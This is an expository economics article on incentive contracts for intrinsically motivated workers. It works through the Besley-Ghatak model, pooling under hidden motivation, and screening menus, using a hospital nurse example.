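# Low-powered incentives for motivated agents when their motivation is hidden or can change

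## The basic result and the assumptions behind it

In economics, a principal is a person or organization that gives a task to someone else, called the agent. Shareholders and hospitals are principals, for example, and the managers and nurses they rely on are agents. Problems arise when their interests differ and the principal cannot easily check the agent's work. The textbook remedy is performance pay, which ties the agent's income to results. Economists call an incentive scheme high-powered when a large part of pay depends on results, and low-powered when little or none of it does.

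A motivated agent gains something from the success of the work itself, apart from pay, and would do much of the work even without a bonus. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Besley and Ghatak concluded that a principal should pay a motivated agent a smaller bonus than an unmotivated one, and sometimes no bonus at all.

The basic result assumes that the principal knows exactly how much the agent cares and that nothing in the contract can change it. Real employers have to guess, agents can misjudge their own motivation, and a few years in a job can make a person care more about it or much less. Each of these complications weakens a different step of the argument for low-powered incentives, so it helps to set out the steps in order.

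### A nurse on the night shift

Suppose a nurse looks after a patient overnight. The hospital can check that she turned up, but not how often she looks in on the patient or how carefully she reads the chart. Besley and Ghatak (2014), in *Solving Agency Problems*, a background paper for the World Bank's World Development Report, point out that attendance is usually easy to measure and the standard of the work much harder. The nurse's care is hidden effort, which the principal (here, the hospital) cannot observe and so cannot write into a contract. The hospital can see whether the patient is better by morning and can base pay on that, but this is a rough guide to her effort, since a careful nurse's patient will sometimes fail to improve.

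The hospital cannot make the nurse more careful by fining her for failure, because of limited liability, the rule that the agent's pay cannot fall below a set minimum. The 2014 paper gives the practical reasons for this rule: few workers have the wealth to post a bond against poor performance, and those who do must trust the employer not to invent a failure and keep the money. The hospital can therefore only add rewards for success on top of a wage floor. It also faces a participation constraint, the condition that the nurse must do at least as well in the job as outside it.

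The agent may care about her work because of its mission, which Besley and Ghatak define as the features of a job or organization that make some people value its success beyond the money they receive. These can include what the organization does, how it does it and who runs it. Equally devoted people may prefer different missions. For example, a nurse who believes in comfort care may be devoted to her work at a hospice but feel that the approach of an intensive-care unit is slightly wrong.

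### The model, step by step

The principal gains π from a success, before paying any bonus, and nothing from a failure. The agent chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success. Effort gives the agent disutility e²/2, so each extra bit of effort is more tiring than the last. The contract pays a fixed wage w regardless of the outcome and a bonus b only on success. The agent's motivation, θ, is the non-monetary value the agent puts on success, and it is zero for someone who works only for money. Both the principal and the agent are risk-neutral.

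The agent's expected payoff is

w + e(b + θ) − e²/2.

A little more effort brings the agent b + θ more often and costs e at the margin. The agent therefore stops at

e = b + θ.

The bonus and the nurse's motivation are perfect substitutes here in raising her effort. A higher fixed wage might persuade her to take the job, but it will not make her check on the patient once more, because she receives it regardless of the outcome. So the principal sets the wage at the minimum and uses the bonus to influence her effort.

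With probability b + θ the principal keeps π − b, which gives it an expected payoff of

(π − b)(b + θ) − w.

Raising the bonus slightly does two things to this sum. Success becomes a little more likely, and each extra success is worth π − b. But the larger bonus also goes out on all the successes that would have happened anyway, and those occur with probability b + θ. The gain and the cost balance when π − b equals b + θ, which gives

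b = (π − θ)/2.

Effort is then (π + θ)/2, and the principal's payoff is (π + θ)²/4 − w.

The bonus is lower because the principal also has to pay it on successes that would have happened anyway. Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, gives the intuition that a motivated agent needs less money to reach a given level of effort. That is true, but the principal is not aiming at a given level of effort. An extra unit of bonus raises the motivated nurse's effort by as much as the unmotivated nurse's. But the motivated nurse succeeds more often to begin with, so the hospital pays more for the same improvement.

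Suppose π = 0.6 and the minimum wage is 0. For an agent with θ = 0, the best bonus is 0.3, effort is 0.3 and the principal's payoff is 0.09. For an agent with θ = 0.2, the best bonus falls to 0.2, effort rises to 0.4 and the principal's payoff rises to 0.16. The agent's payoff also rises, from 0.045 to 0.08, despite the smaller bonus.

The formula (π − θ)/2 applies to an agent who cares less than the principal does and has poor alternatives. Two other cases require separate solutions.

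If the agent cares at least as much as the principal (θ ≥ π), the formula gives a bonus that is zero or negative. A negative bonus would penalize success, and Besley and Ghatak show that no principal gains from one. The best bonus is therefore zero, and the principal relies on motivation alone. With π = 0.3 and θ = 0.4, for example, the agent supplies effort of 0.4 without a bonus, and the principal gets 0.12.

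If the agent has a good alternative, the bonus that suits the principal may be too small to keep the agent. Write u for what the agent could get elsewhere. The principal now raises the bonus until the job is worth exactly u, and it raises the bonus in preference to the wage because a bonus also buys effort. The result is

b = √(2(u − w)) − θ,

with effort equal to √(2(u − w)). Let u be 0.125 in the running example. An agent with θ = 0 gets a bonus of 0.5, and an agent with θ = 0.2 gets 0.3. Both put in effort of 0.5, and both end up with 0.125. Motivation has bought no extra effort at all. The principal keeps the benefit, earning 0.15 from the motivated agent and 0.05 from the other. Ghatak describes the bonus in this situation as taxing away the agent's motivation payoff, which is blunt but accurate.

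### Why the bonus has to be a cost

None of this would hold if the nurse were rich. The hospital could then promise her the whole value of success, b = π, and charge her a fee in advance. She would become the residual claimant, the person who keeps whatever the work produces. Her effort would be π + θ, the level that maximizes the joint payoff of the two sides. In the running example, if she has no other prospects, the hospital could charge a nurse with θ = 0.2 up to 0.32 and a nurse with θ = 0 up to 0.18. Both would get the same bonus of 0.6, so motivation would affect only the fee, and the hospital would no longer use a low-powered contract.

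Under limited liability, the principal cannot charge the fee. Without it, a principal that offered b = π would give the agent the whole gain from success and still owe the fixed wage. Borrowing would not solve the problem, according to the 2014 paper, because a bank that lent the nurse the money would have the same difficulty securing repayment that the hospital has securing effort. The principal therefore sets a lower bonus and accepts less effort. Ghatak and Wahhaj (2025), in *Motivational investments and financial incentives*, describe the standard bonus as a trade-off between providing incentives and extracting rent, where rent is what the agent receives beyond the amount needed to keep the agent in the job.

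The claim that motivated agents should have weak incentives is therefore only about what is best for a principal who pays for effort out of its own pocket. At θ = 0.2, the two sides together get 0.24, but they would have got 0.32 with effort of 0.8. A patient, or anyone else who cares about success and doesn't fund the bonus, would want a larger bonus even for the devoted nurse. If bonuses were free to the principal, it would have no reason to limit them for any agent.

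### Who works where

Besley and Ghatak next let principals compete for agents. There are two missions and a commercial sector. A motivated agent gains most from success under the agent's own mission, less under the other mission, and nothing beyond pay in a commercial firm. An assignment of agents to principals is stable if no principal and agent who aren't already working together could agree on a contract that makes both strictly better off.

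Only matches between employers and workers who share a mission are stable. Suppose a hospice employs a nurse who believes in aggressive treatment, and an intensive-care unit employs one who believes in comfort care. The hospice would rather have the comfort-care nurse unless she costs more to hire than the other nurse, and the intensive-care unit would rather keep her only if she costs less. Both conditions can't hold, so at least one employer will make the other's nurse an offer.

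Competition also determines the outside option. Under full employment, commercial firms bid for workers until their profits fall to zero. If a commercial success is worth 0.5 and the minimum wage is 0, their workers get the full 0.5 as a bonus, and the job is worth 0.125 to them, the value of u used above. The mission-oriented employer then pays a bonus of 0.3, exactly θ less than the commercial bonus. Under unemployment, the commercial bonus drops to 0.25 and the mission-oriented bonus to 0.2.

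A mission-oriented employer can pay larger bonuses than commercial firms do, as Besley and Ghatak concede in a footnote, if it values success very highly and hires people who care only a little. With unemployment, π = 0.8 and θ = 0.1, it would pay a bonus of 0.35.

### Small bonuses and hard work

It follows, counterintuitively, that among mission-oriented organizations, those that pay larger bonuses should get less effort. The four organizations below all value success at 0.6, pay a minimum wage of 0 and hire from people with equally poor alternatives. They differ only in how well the agent fits the mission.

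| Motivation (θ) | Bonus | Effort | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0900 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.1600 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.2025 |

Across these four organizations, effort is 0.05 lower for each additional 0.05 of bonus. But e = b + θ holds within each organization, so raising the bonus there by 0.05 would raise effort by 0.05. Besley and Ghatak call the negative relationship across organizations a pure selection effect. Some organizations have poorly matched staff and pay bonuses for that reason, so the 2014 paper treats incentive pay as a symptom of weak motivation.

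The prediction holds only if the organizations differ in θ and little else. If they differed mainly in π, bonus and effort would rise together, since both increase with π. And if outside options were good enough to determine the bonus in every organization, effort would be the same in all of them and the correlation would be zero, as Ghatak notes.

The 2014 paper reports evidence relevant to this result from a study by Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger of public projects in Nigeria. A one-standard-deviation increase in officials' autonomy was associated with a 14% increase in project completion, while an equal increase in performance-based management was associated with a 12% lower completion rate. Selection would produce that pattern, but so would performance management that did real damage, for instance by pulling officials towards whatever their superiors measured. The association alone cannot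 distinguish between the two explanations. Within a single workforce, the effect of pay can be positive. The same paper cites a study of tree planters whose productivity rose by about 20% after a move from a fixed wage to a piece rate.

Besley and Ghatak cited evidence from hospitals in 2005. Studies of American hospitals found that for-profit ones relied significantly more than nonprofit ones on performance bonuses, relative to base salary, to pay their managers. In nonprofit hospitals, top managers' pay became more closely tied to economic performance where managed care had spread and competition had increased, which is consistent with a rise in what those managers could earn elsewhere. These findings fit the theory fairly well, but none of the studies measured θ. Other theories also predict weak incentives in nonprofit hospitals, including one in which a bonus for the measurable part of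 a job draws effort away from the rest. Ghatak still listed measuring θ as an open question in 2026.

### What the principal knows, and what stays fixed

In this literature, a type is a characteristic of the agent, usually motivation, that the principal may be unable to see. Besley and Ghatak assume that the types of principals and agents are "perfectly observable". Without this assumption, a principal who does not know θ cannot compute the bonus b = (π − θ)/2. The matching argument also depends on it, because the hospice bids for the comfort-care nurse in particular and must be able to tell her from her colleague.

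In an extension, the principal also uses this knowledge to adjust the mission to suit the agent. Because the principal's payoff depends on the sum π + θ, moving slightly away from its own preferred mission can benefit the principal if the agent's motivation rises by more than π falls. In Besley and Ghatak's worked example, the best mission lies exactly halfway between what the two sides want, and adopting it lowers the bonus and raises effort. A principal who misread the agent would compromise in the wrong direction.

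The other assumption, which Besley and Ghatak state in a footnote, is that the level of intrinsic motivation is given. In another footnote, they add that the agent's non-monetary payoffs do not depend on monetary incentives, and acknowledge that behavioural economists assume the contrary. The mission example does not really relax this, because changing the mission changes how much a particular agent gets out of success but does not change the agent's tastes.

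Their conclusion leaves for later work the sources of motivation and the possibility that it is "crowded in or out by actions that the principal can take". It does not discuss hidden types, and it mentions asymmetric information only in passing, as one of the frictions that might keep people from finding the right employer. The omission matters because Besley and Ghatak (2018), in *Prosocial motivation and incentives*, emphasize that differences in motivation make it more important to select the right agents. Selection requires some way of telling agents apart. In his 2026 lectures, Ghatak still lists hidden motivation among the open questions and warns that screening becomes tricky when employers can see neither ability nor motivation. On the sources of motivation, Besley and Ghatak (2023), in *The Evolution of Motivation*, observed that existing analyses take its distribution as given.

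There are really three different ways for the 2005 assumptions to fail, and they break different lines of the derivation.

Suppose the nurse knows how much she cares, θ, but the hospital does not. She still chooses e = b + θ, but the hospital can no longer use its formula for the bonus, because the formula depends on θ. It may have to set one bonus for everybody, or look for a contract that leads her to reveal θ.

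Suppose the nurse is new to the ward and does not yet know whether she will find the work worthwhile. She acts on a guess about θ, and the hospital's offer may change that guess. For example, she may take a generous bonus as a warning about the job. This is one way crowding out can happen, where offering payment or control reduces non-monetary motivation.

Or the nurse may know how motivated she is, but her motivation may change. If θ depends on the bonus, raising the bonus by one unit raises effort by one unit plus the resulting change in θ, so effort falls if θ drops by more than the bonus rises. The workplace can also change motivation. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Market Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, model workers who gain or lose motivation through socialization with colleagues, and Ghatak and Wahhaj model firms that spend money on building it.

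The remedy depends on the problem. If the hospital's ignorance of θ were the only problem, an interview that revealed θ exactly would restore the 2005 contract. An interview would help much less if the nurse did not know θ herself. And if working on the ward changes what she cares about, an answer that was correct when she was hired could be wrong a year later.

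## One contract for agents whose motivation cannot be seen

Suppose the hospital knows the mix of people who apply for its night shift but cannot tell how much any one applicant cares. Each nurse knows her own θ. Everything else stays as it was, and the nurses' alternatives are poor enough that all would take the job at the minimum wage. The answer here is derived from Besley and Ghatak's 2005 model but is not their result. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, have since proved a more general theorem that also leads to a single contract.

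### The best single bonus

Start with a pooling contract, one contract for agents of every type. It pays the minimum wage w and a bonus b on success. A nurse with motivation θ still supplies effort of b + θ, so the hospital's expected payoff from a nurse drawn at random is

(π − b)(b + m) − w,

where m is the average of θ among the nurses. Only the average matters, because effort rises one for one with θ. The expression is the same as in the baseline model with m in place of θ, and so is the solution:

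b = (π − m)/2.

The payoff is (π + m)²/4 − w.

In the running example, π is 0.6 and the minimum wage is 0. Suppose half the nurses have θ = 0 and half have θ = 0.2. The average θ is 0.1, the best single bonus is 0.25, and the hospital earns 0.1225 per nurse. It would earn the same if every nurse had θ = 0.1.

A hospital that could see θ would pay bonuses of 0.3 and 0.2 and earn 0.125 on average. Not seeing it therefore costs 0.0025, or 2% of the payoff. In general, the hospital's payoff from a nurse falls by the square of the distance between the bonus she gets and the bonus that would suit her type, (π − θ)/2. The pooled bonus misses that figure by (θ − m)/2. Squaring the miss and averaging over the nurses gives an expected loss of

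Var(θ)/4,

a quarter of the variance of motivation. The loss is smaller than this if some nurses care more than the hospital does (θ above π), since the best bonus for them is zero and not a negative figure.

| Nurse | Bonus | Effort | Hospital's payoff | Nurse's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0, hospital sees θ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.0450 |
| θ = 0, θ hidden | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0875 | 0.0313 |
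| θ = 0.2, hospital sees θ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.0800 |
| θ = 0.2, θ hidden | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.1575 | 0.1013 |

The devoted nurse gains about 0.021 because the hospital cannot see her type. Such a gain is called an information rent. Her colleague loses about 0.014, since the hospital now pays her as if she cared a little. Average effort is 0.35 whether or not the hospital can see the nurses' types, so patients as a group recover equally often, but the gap between the best and worst care doubles when it cannot. The hospital and nurses together gain slightly overall, by an eighth of the variance, because effort has shifted towards the nurse who gets more out of a success.

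The hospital does need to know the average, but it loses little if its estimate is somewhat off. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) lists among the drawbacks of optimal contracts that they rely on perfect knowledge of the inputs and are sensitive to small changes in them. Neither drawback does much harm in this model. A hospital that wrongly assumed that its whole staff were devoted nurses, with θ = 0.2, would set the bonus at 0.2 and earn 0.12 instead of 0.1225.

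### Why a menu does not help

The hospital might hope to recover the lost 0.0025 by letting each nurse choose from a screening menu, which is a set of contracts designed so that each type picks a different one. Each contract would consist of a wage and a bonus, and the hospital would like the devoted nurse to pick a bonus of 0.2 and her colleague to pick 0.3.

If both contracts carry the minimum wage, every nurse chooses the bonus of 0.3. To attract anyone to the bonus of 0.2, the hospital would have to pair it with a higher wage. A nurse's payoff from a contract, once she has chosen her effort, is w + (b + θ)²/2. Going from a bonus of 0.3 to one of 0.2 therefore lowers the devoted nurse's payoff by (0.5² − 0.4²)/2, or 0.045, but lowers her colleague's by only (0.3² − 0.2²)/2, or 0.025. Any wage increase large enough to attract the devoted nurse to the smaller bonus will also attract her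 colleague.

The devoted nurse minds more because she succeeds more often and so collects the bonus more often. For a rise in the bonus from b₁ to b₂, an agent's gain is

(b₂ − b₁)(θ + (b₁ + b₂)/2),

which increases with θ. A menu that separates the types must therefore give the larger bonus to the more motivated agent. The hospital wants the opposite.

With two types, this conflict is enough to rule out menus. The types are θ_L and θ_H, with θ_H the larger, and they pick bonuses b_L and b_H, so b_H must be at least b_L. If we ignore wages for now, the hospital's payoff from each type is a parabola in the bonus that peaks at (π − θ)/2, and this peak is at a higher bonus for the less motivated type.

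Now suppose b_H is larger than b_L. If b_L is below the peak for the less motivated type, the hospital gains by raising b_L. If b_L is at or past that peak, then b_H is past both peaks, and the hospital gains by lowering b_H. The hospital can therefore keep gaining until the two bonuses are equal. It can't save on wages by offering separate contracts, because a pooling contract already pays the minimum wage. So the best menu contains one contract, with the minimum wage and a bonus of (π − m)/2. The same argument, applied to neighbouring groups, covers any number of types.

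In the running example, the hospital could separate the nurses by giving the devoted one a bonus of 0.3 and the other a bonus of 0.2 with an extra 0.025 in wages. It would earn 0.15 from the devoted nurse and 0.055 from her colleague, an average of 0.1025. Even if it could avoid paying the extra wages, the average would be 0.115, less than the 0.1225 from a single contract.

Economists call this problem non-responsiveness. The principal wants the contract to vary with the agent's type in one direction, but because agents choose the contract they prefer, it can vary only in the opposite direction. The principal therefore does best by offering every type the same contract.

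The idea goes back to *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems* (Guesnerie and Laffont, 1984), which considers a planner who allocates workers to a firm whose members run it and share its income equally. Only the members know how productive the firm is. The planner would like a more productive firm to have more workers. But each new worker takes an equal share of the income and adds less than that to it, so the existing members lose, and they lose more in a more productive firm. A more productive firm therefore demands more compensation for each extra worker, and a scheme that leads firms to report honestly has to give the more productive ones fewer workers. Guesnerie and Laffont concluded that the planner should set the same number of workers whatever the firm reports, in which case "the optimal mechanism does not extract any usable information".

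They also studied cases where the planner's wishes and the firm's incentives conflict over only part of the range of productivity. The best allocation then varies over some of the range and is flat over the rest. With the nurses, the conflict covers the whole range because (π − θ)/2 falls steadily as θ rises.

### What a small bonus reveals

Low-powered pay still makes sense for the workforce as a whole, although the hospital can no longer fit the bonus to each person. It still pays a bonus of 0.25, less than the 0.3 it would offer to people who work only for money, and the more devoted its staff are on average, the lower the bonus should be.

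This changes what an outsider can learn from pay. Across hospitals that value success equally, smaller bonuses should still go with higher average effort. Within one hospital the relationship disappears, because everyone gets the same bonus while effort ranges from 0.25 to 0.45. A small bonus is therefore no evidence that the nurse who receives it is motivated. At most it is evidence of her colleagues' average motivation, and only to somebody who knows π, because a hospital that valued success at 0.5 and hired unmotivated nurses would also pay 0.25. Besley and Ghatak's 2014 description of incentive pay as a symptom of weak motivation could at best apply to a workforce, rather than to an individual.

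In this example, information about motivation is far more useful for deciding whom to hire than for setting bonuses. A perfect test of θ would be worth 0.0025 per nurse to a hospital that used it only to set bonuses. Under the single contract, the hospital earns 0.1575 from a devoted nurse and 0.0875 from a less devoted one, a difference of 0.07. This supports the emphasis on selection in Besley and Ghatak's 2018 review.

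### If effort is not quadratic in cost

Because the effort cost was quadratic, effort rose linearly with θ, so the hospital needed to know only the average θ. The quadratic cost also made the ideal bonus fall as θ rose, so the hospital's wishes conflicted with the nurses' incentives. Either result can fail under a different cost function.

The best bonus can depend on the spread of motivation as well as its average. If effort costs e³/3, a nurse chooses e = √(b + θ). The best bonus is then 0.133 when all staff have θ = 0.1, but 0.147 when they are split equally between θ = 0 and θ = 0.2. The spread raises the bonus because the square root is steepest near zero, so money raises the unmotivated nurse's effort more than the devoted nurse's. If effort costs e^1.5/1.5, the devoted nurse responds more strongly, and the spread lowers the best bonus from 0.367 to 0.359. In both cases the hospital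 has to know how motivation is distributed, and its loss from offering everyone the same bonus is no longer a quarter of the variance in motivation.

The second property can fail more severely. Suppose a nurse can work an ordinary shift, which costs her nothing and leaves the patient better with probability 0.2, or a careful shift, which costs her 0.25 and raises the probability to 0.7. She works carefully if b + θ is at least 0.5. A nurse with θ = 0 would need a bonus of 0.5, which would leave the hospital only 0.07, so it would rather pay her nothing and earn 0.12. A nurse with θ = 0.2 needs a bonus of only 0.3, which leaves the hospital 0.21. A hospital that could see θ would therefore pay the nurse with θ = 0.2 more than the nurse with θ = 0, the reverse of the 2005 result.

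In this example the hospital wants to give the larger bonus to the more motivated nurse, as a separating menu must, so non-responsiveness cannot be a reason for pooling. But a menu still gains the hospital nothing. The unmotivated nurse could take the contract with the bonus of 0.3, work an ordinary shift and collect the bonus one time in five, for an expected 0.06. To make her accept a contract without a bonus, the hospital would have to add 0.06 to her wage. The hospital earns 0.06 from her either way, so it may as well offer everyone the bonus of 0.3.

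Gottlieb and Moreira's theorem explains why. It applies when both sides are risk-neutral, the agent has limited liability and there are two outcomes. It places almost no restriction on the cost of effort or on how types vary. Hidden motivation fits if we treat e²/2 − θe as the cost of effort. This step is not in the paper but is consistent with it, since Gottlieb and Moreira allow agents to get private benefits from what they do.

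The proof starts with any menu and removes every contract except the one with the largest bonus. No agent leaves, because each can still get at least zero by making no effort. An agent who had picked one of the removed contracts did so because, at the effort she was making, it paid her at least as much as the remaining one. At that effort, then, switching her to the remaining contract costs the principal nothing. The larger bonus also makes her work harder, and each additional success is worth π − b to the principal.

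Gottlieb and Moreira distinguish this reason for pooling from non-responsiveness. They argue that a menu does not help because a risk-neutral agent always chooses the contract that costs the principal most at the agent's level of effort. Both reasons apply in the quadratic model. The *Supplement to “Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard”* (2022) extends the theorem to menus with random payments, so lotteries do not help either.

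The case for a single contract is therefore much safer than the case for a small bonus. A single contract may also fit what employers and buyers do. Gottlieb and Moreira cite Bajari and Tadelis, who reported in 2001 that construction contracts rarely involve menus and mostly pay either a fixed price or the builder's costs plus a margin. This is weak support because Bajari and Tadelis explained the pattern differently, by the expense of writing every contingency into a contract.

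### The other conditions

Risk neutrality matters because a risk-averse nurse would value a smaller bonus and a higher wage as insurance. Removing the contract that offers them would improve her effort but expose her to more risk, and the hospital would have to weigh one against the other. *Limited liability and non-responsiveness in agency models* (Castro-Pires and Moreira, 2021) shows that with a risk-averse agent, limited liability still leads the principal to pool the most efficient types, and gives conditions under which the principal pools all types. *Motivating with Simple Contracts* (Escobar and Pulgar, 2016) also derives partial pooling from hidden effort and hidden types, because a more productive agent may be better at manipulating the contract's terms.

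The result also requires all types to agree on which contracts give stronger incentives. They always agree when success and failure are the only outcomes, because the strength of a contract then depends only on its bonus. Gottlieb and Moreira construct a case with more outcomes in which hard work by each type makes a different outcome likely. The cheapest way to motivate each type is to pay only for that type's outcome, and the principal offers as many contracts as there are types. The result generally still holds when types disagree only slightly.

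The pooled-bonus formula also requires that no θ is negative. An opposed agent, who loses when the mission succeeds, may make no effort when the bonus is small. Because effort cannot fall below zero, the hospital can then no longer use the average.

Because nurses have poor outside options, they all stay when the hospital withdraws a contract. If some would leave, separating the types can be optimal even when there are only two, as Gottlieb and Moreira show in the supplement. The argument also depends on effort being hidden. When the hospital can observe effort, a contract can specify the work as well as the pay, and a menu of contracts becomes useful again.

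## Menus of contracts that lead workers to reveal their motivation

A hospital can count a nurse's hours but cannot see how carefully she reads a chart. A nurse who cares about the patients minds an extra hour on the ward less than a colleague who is there for the money, so the hospital can tell them apart by offering a choice between a light workload with modest pay and a heavy workload with better pay. It sets the terms so that only the motivated nurse chooses the heavy workload.

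### Building a menu for two types

Let e now be the workload, which the contract fixes. Each unit is worth π to the hospital. A nurse who does e for pay of w gets w + θe − e²/2, and her alternatives are worth zero. As before, π is 0.6, and θ is 0 for half the nurses and 0.2 for the other half.

A hospital that could see θ would set each workload at π + θ and pay just enough to keep the nurse. The unmotivated nurse would do 0.6 for pay of 0.18, while the motivated nurse would do 0.8 for 0.16 because she gets part of her reward from the work itself.

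The motivated nurse would do better to choose her unmotivated colleague's contract. Its pay of 0.18 exactly covers the effort cost of its workload of 0.6, so she would keep her whole non-monetary benefit, 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The unmotivated nurse has no reason to choose the motivated nurse's contract, since its workload of 0.8 has an effort cost of 0.32 and it pays only 0.16. The hospital therefore has to pay the motivated nurse not to take the lighter contract. Her information rent is θe_L, where e_L is the workload in her colleague's contract.

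The hospital could leave both workloads alone and raise her pay by 0.12. But the rent depends on e_L, so it can save money by making the lighter contract lighter still. Cutting e_L by a small unit loses π − e_L on each unmotivated nurse and saves θ on each motivated one. If a share μ of the nurses are motivated, the loss and the saving balance at

e_L = π − θμ/(1 − μ),

which is 0.4 here.

| What the hospital offers | Unmotivated nurse (workload, pay) | Motivated nurse (workload, pay) | Hospital's average payoff |
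|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored contracts, θ visible | 0.6, 0.18 | 0.8, 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Menu with the same workloads | 0.6, 0.18 | 0.8, 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Best menu | 0.4, 0.08 | 0.8, 0.24 | 0.20 |
| One contract for both | 0.6, 0.18 | 0.6, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Heavy workload only | not hired | 0.8, 0.16 | 0.16 |

The motivated nurse gets the rent and an efficient workload. Her colleague gets no rent and does less than the efficient amount of work, although she has no reason to misreport her motivation. Barigozzi and Burani derive this menu as a benchmark in *Bidimensional Screening with Intrinsically Motivated Workers*, a draft from December 2013. They also show that if motivated workers are common enough, the others' workload, e_L, falls to zero and the employer stops hiring them. In the example, this happens once three-quarters of the nurses are motivated.

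Not observing θ lowers the hospital's payoff by 0.05 per nurse, or a fifth, compared with 2% when effort was hidden. The loss is larger here because a hospital that controls the workload and knows θ can keep the whole gain from employing the nurse.

The hospital also has to stick to the terms of the contracts it offers. Once a nurse picks the light contract, the hospital knows she is unmotivated, and both would gain from raising her workload to 0.6. But if nurses expected the hospital to offer this change, the motivated ones would pick the light contract too.

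### When ability is hidden as well

A nurse may volunteer for long hours because she cares or because she is skilled and finds the job easy. *Screening Workers for Ability and Motivation* (Barigozzi and Burani, 2016) studies a firm that can observe effort but not ability or motivation. The firm offers a salary for each level of effort, and the salary need not be proportional to effort.

Each unit of effort produces output worth 1. A worker's motivation is either zero or θ, and effort e costs an able worker e²/2 and a less able one ke²/2, with k between 1 and 2. Of the four resulting types, the able, motivated worker is the most valuable to the firm and the less able, unmotivated worker the least. Either of the other two can rank second. If the firm could observe ability and motivation, it would ask for effort of 1 from the able, unmotivated worker and (1 + θ)/k from the less able, motivated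 one. Barigozzi and Burani say that motivation prevails when the second figure is larger, which happens if θ exceeds k − 1, and that ability prevails otherwise.

Motivation and ability can't be combined into a single measure of willingness to work, because the ranking of the two middle types depends on the workload. Motivation makes every unit of work easier by the same amount, while low ability adds a difficulty that grows with each further unit. The motivated but less able worker therefore finds a small job easier than the able, unmotivated worker does, and a large job harder. The ranking switches at e = 2θ/(k − 1).

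Barigozzi and Burani, in *Online Appendix for “Screening Workers for Ability and Motivation”*, work out the case in which all four types are equally common. If effort costs the less able workers 20% more (k = 1.2), their formulas give these contracts:

| Motivation (θ) | Best menu for the firm |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | The two less able types share a contract |
| 0.05 to 0.13 | Four contracts, with more effort from the able, unmotivated type than from the less able, motivated type |
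| 0.13 to 0.24 | The two middle types share a contract |
| 0.24 to 0.33 | Four contracts, with more effort from the less able, motivated type than from the able, unmotivated type |
| Above 0.33 | The two unmotivated types share a contract |

The firm separates all four types whenever it can. For each type, it has a preferred effort level, which balances output against the rents that the contract creates for workers who might imitate that type. If workers will sort themselves into the four contracts with these levels, merging any two can only lower profit. The firm merges contracts when its preferred effort levels rank the types in an order that workers' own choices would not match.

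Turning away the weakest type is also a mistake when full separation is feasible. If motivation prevails, for example, the rents created by that type's contract grow with the square of its effort, while the output grows in proportion. A small enough job therefore always brings in more than it costs. (The appendix does have the firm exclude this type in a thin slice of the third row, around θ = 0.14, but this looks like a slip. At that value a menu that hires everyone, with the middle types sharing a contract, can earn 0.447 per applicant, against 0.379 under the exclusion contract.)

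### Labour donations and overtime

If employers could observe ability and motivation, able, unmotivated workers would earn the most and less able, motivated workers the least. When employers can't observe them, motivated workers earn more than unmotivated workers of equal ability. In an earlier draft, *Intrinsic Motivation in the Labor Market*, Barigozzi and Burani (2013) point out that this does not match the prediction of low pay for motivated workers in Besley and Ghatak (2005) and other papers.

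The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In the two-nurse menu, the motivated nurse earns three times as much as her colleague for twice the work. She is paid 0.24, while an unmotivated nurse would want 0.32 for the same workload. The difference of 0.08 is a labour donation, meaning work that someone supplies for less than an unmotivated person would accept. If the hospital could see θ, the donation would be 0.16, so she keeps half of that as rent.

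Barigozzi and Burani use a hospital as their example. They report that in the United States, part-time contracts require about 24 hours a week, full-time nurses average about 43, and nurses can choose paid overtime up to a total of 60. Part-time nurses earn less per hour, and overtime hours are paid at a higher rate. Their model predicts that able, motivated nurses will choose the most overtime and that less able, unmotivated ones will work part-time.

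They cite a survey by Bae of hospital nurses in North Carolina and West Virginia in 2010–2011. Of those who worked overtime, 33.2% did so voluntarily and for pay, and 46.3% of these volunteers said that they "like to work overtime". That fits the model, but more than half of the volunteers did not give this reason. The figures also don't measure ability or devotion to patients, so they can't distinguish devoted nurses from those who would choose the same contract because they need the money, for example to pay a large mortgage.

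### Whether a worker can be too motivated

Barigozzi and Burani concluded in the earlier draft that "very high motivation is not a desirable workers' characteristic". They argued that social welfare was highest when motivation was high but still mattered less than ability. They used the term paid volunteers for less able, motivated workers who enjoy their assigned work enough to do it for nothing. The firm still has to pay them, because otherwise they would take a contract meant for someone else. In rare cases such a worker would like to do more than the contract specifies, and the firm has to forbid unpaid overtime so that workers keep choosing the contracts meant for them.

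By December 2013 the claim had become that very high motivation "might not be" desirable for the employer. Barigozzi and Burani dropped this claim from the abstract of their 2016 article, where they report that the firm makes higher profits when motivation prevails, because of labour donations.

Barigozzi and Burani explain in the online appendix how both observations can be true. They compare the case where motivation prevails with the one where ability does, and find that rents and profits are both higher in the first. A rise in θ makes effort less burdensome for motivated workers, which benefits the firm in proportion to their effort. It also raises the rent they could get by imitating another worker, in proportion to that worker's effort. When motivation prevails, motivated workers exert more effort than the workers they might imitate, so the firm's benefit exceeds the extra rent.

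In the equal-shares example with k = 1.2, raising θ from 0.1 to 0.3 roughly doubles the average rent, from 0.059 to 0.122, but the firm's profit also rises, from 0.436 to 0.465. Total welfare rises from 0.494 to 0.587, although the gap between it and the full-information level widens. The drafts were right about the rents and distortions, but these do not make motivation undesirable. When ability prevails, however, the proof that profit rises with θ needs an extra condition, and profit can fall slightly for some mixes of workers.

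### Competing employers

The results above assume a single employer, whereas *Competition and Screening with Skilled and Motivated Workers* (Barigozzi and Burani, 2014) models two firms competing for workers. One firm has a mission and the other seeks only profit, and motivated workers enjoy the work only at the mission-oriented firm. If one firm is much more productive, it hires everybody. If the two are fairly similar in productivity, motivated workers join the mission-oriented firm and the others join the profit-seeking one, whatever their ability.

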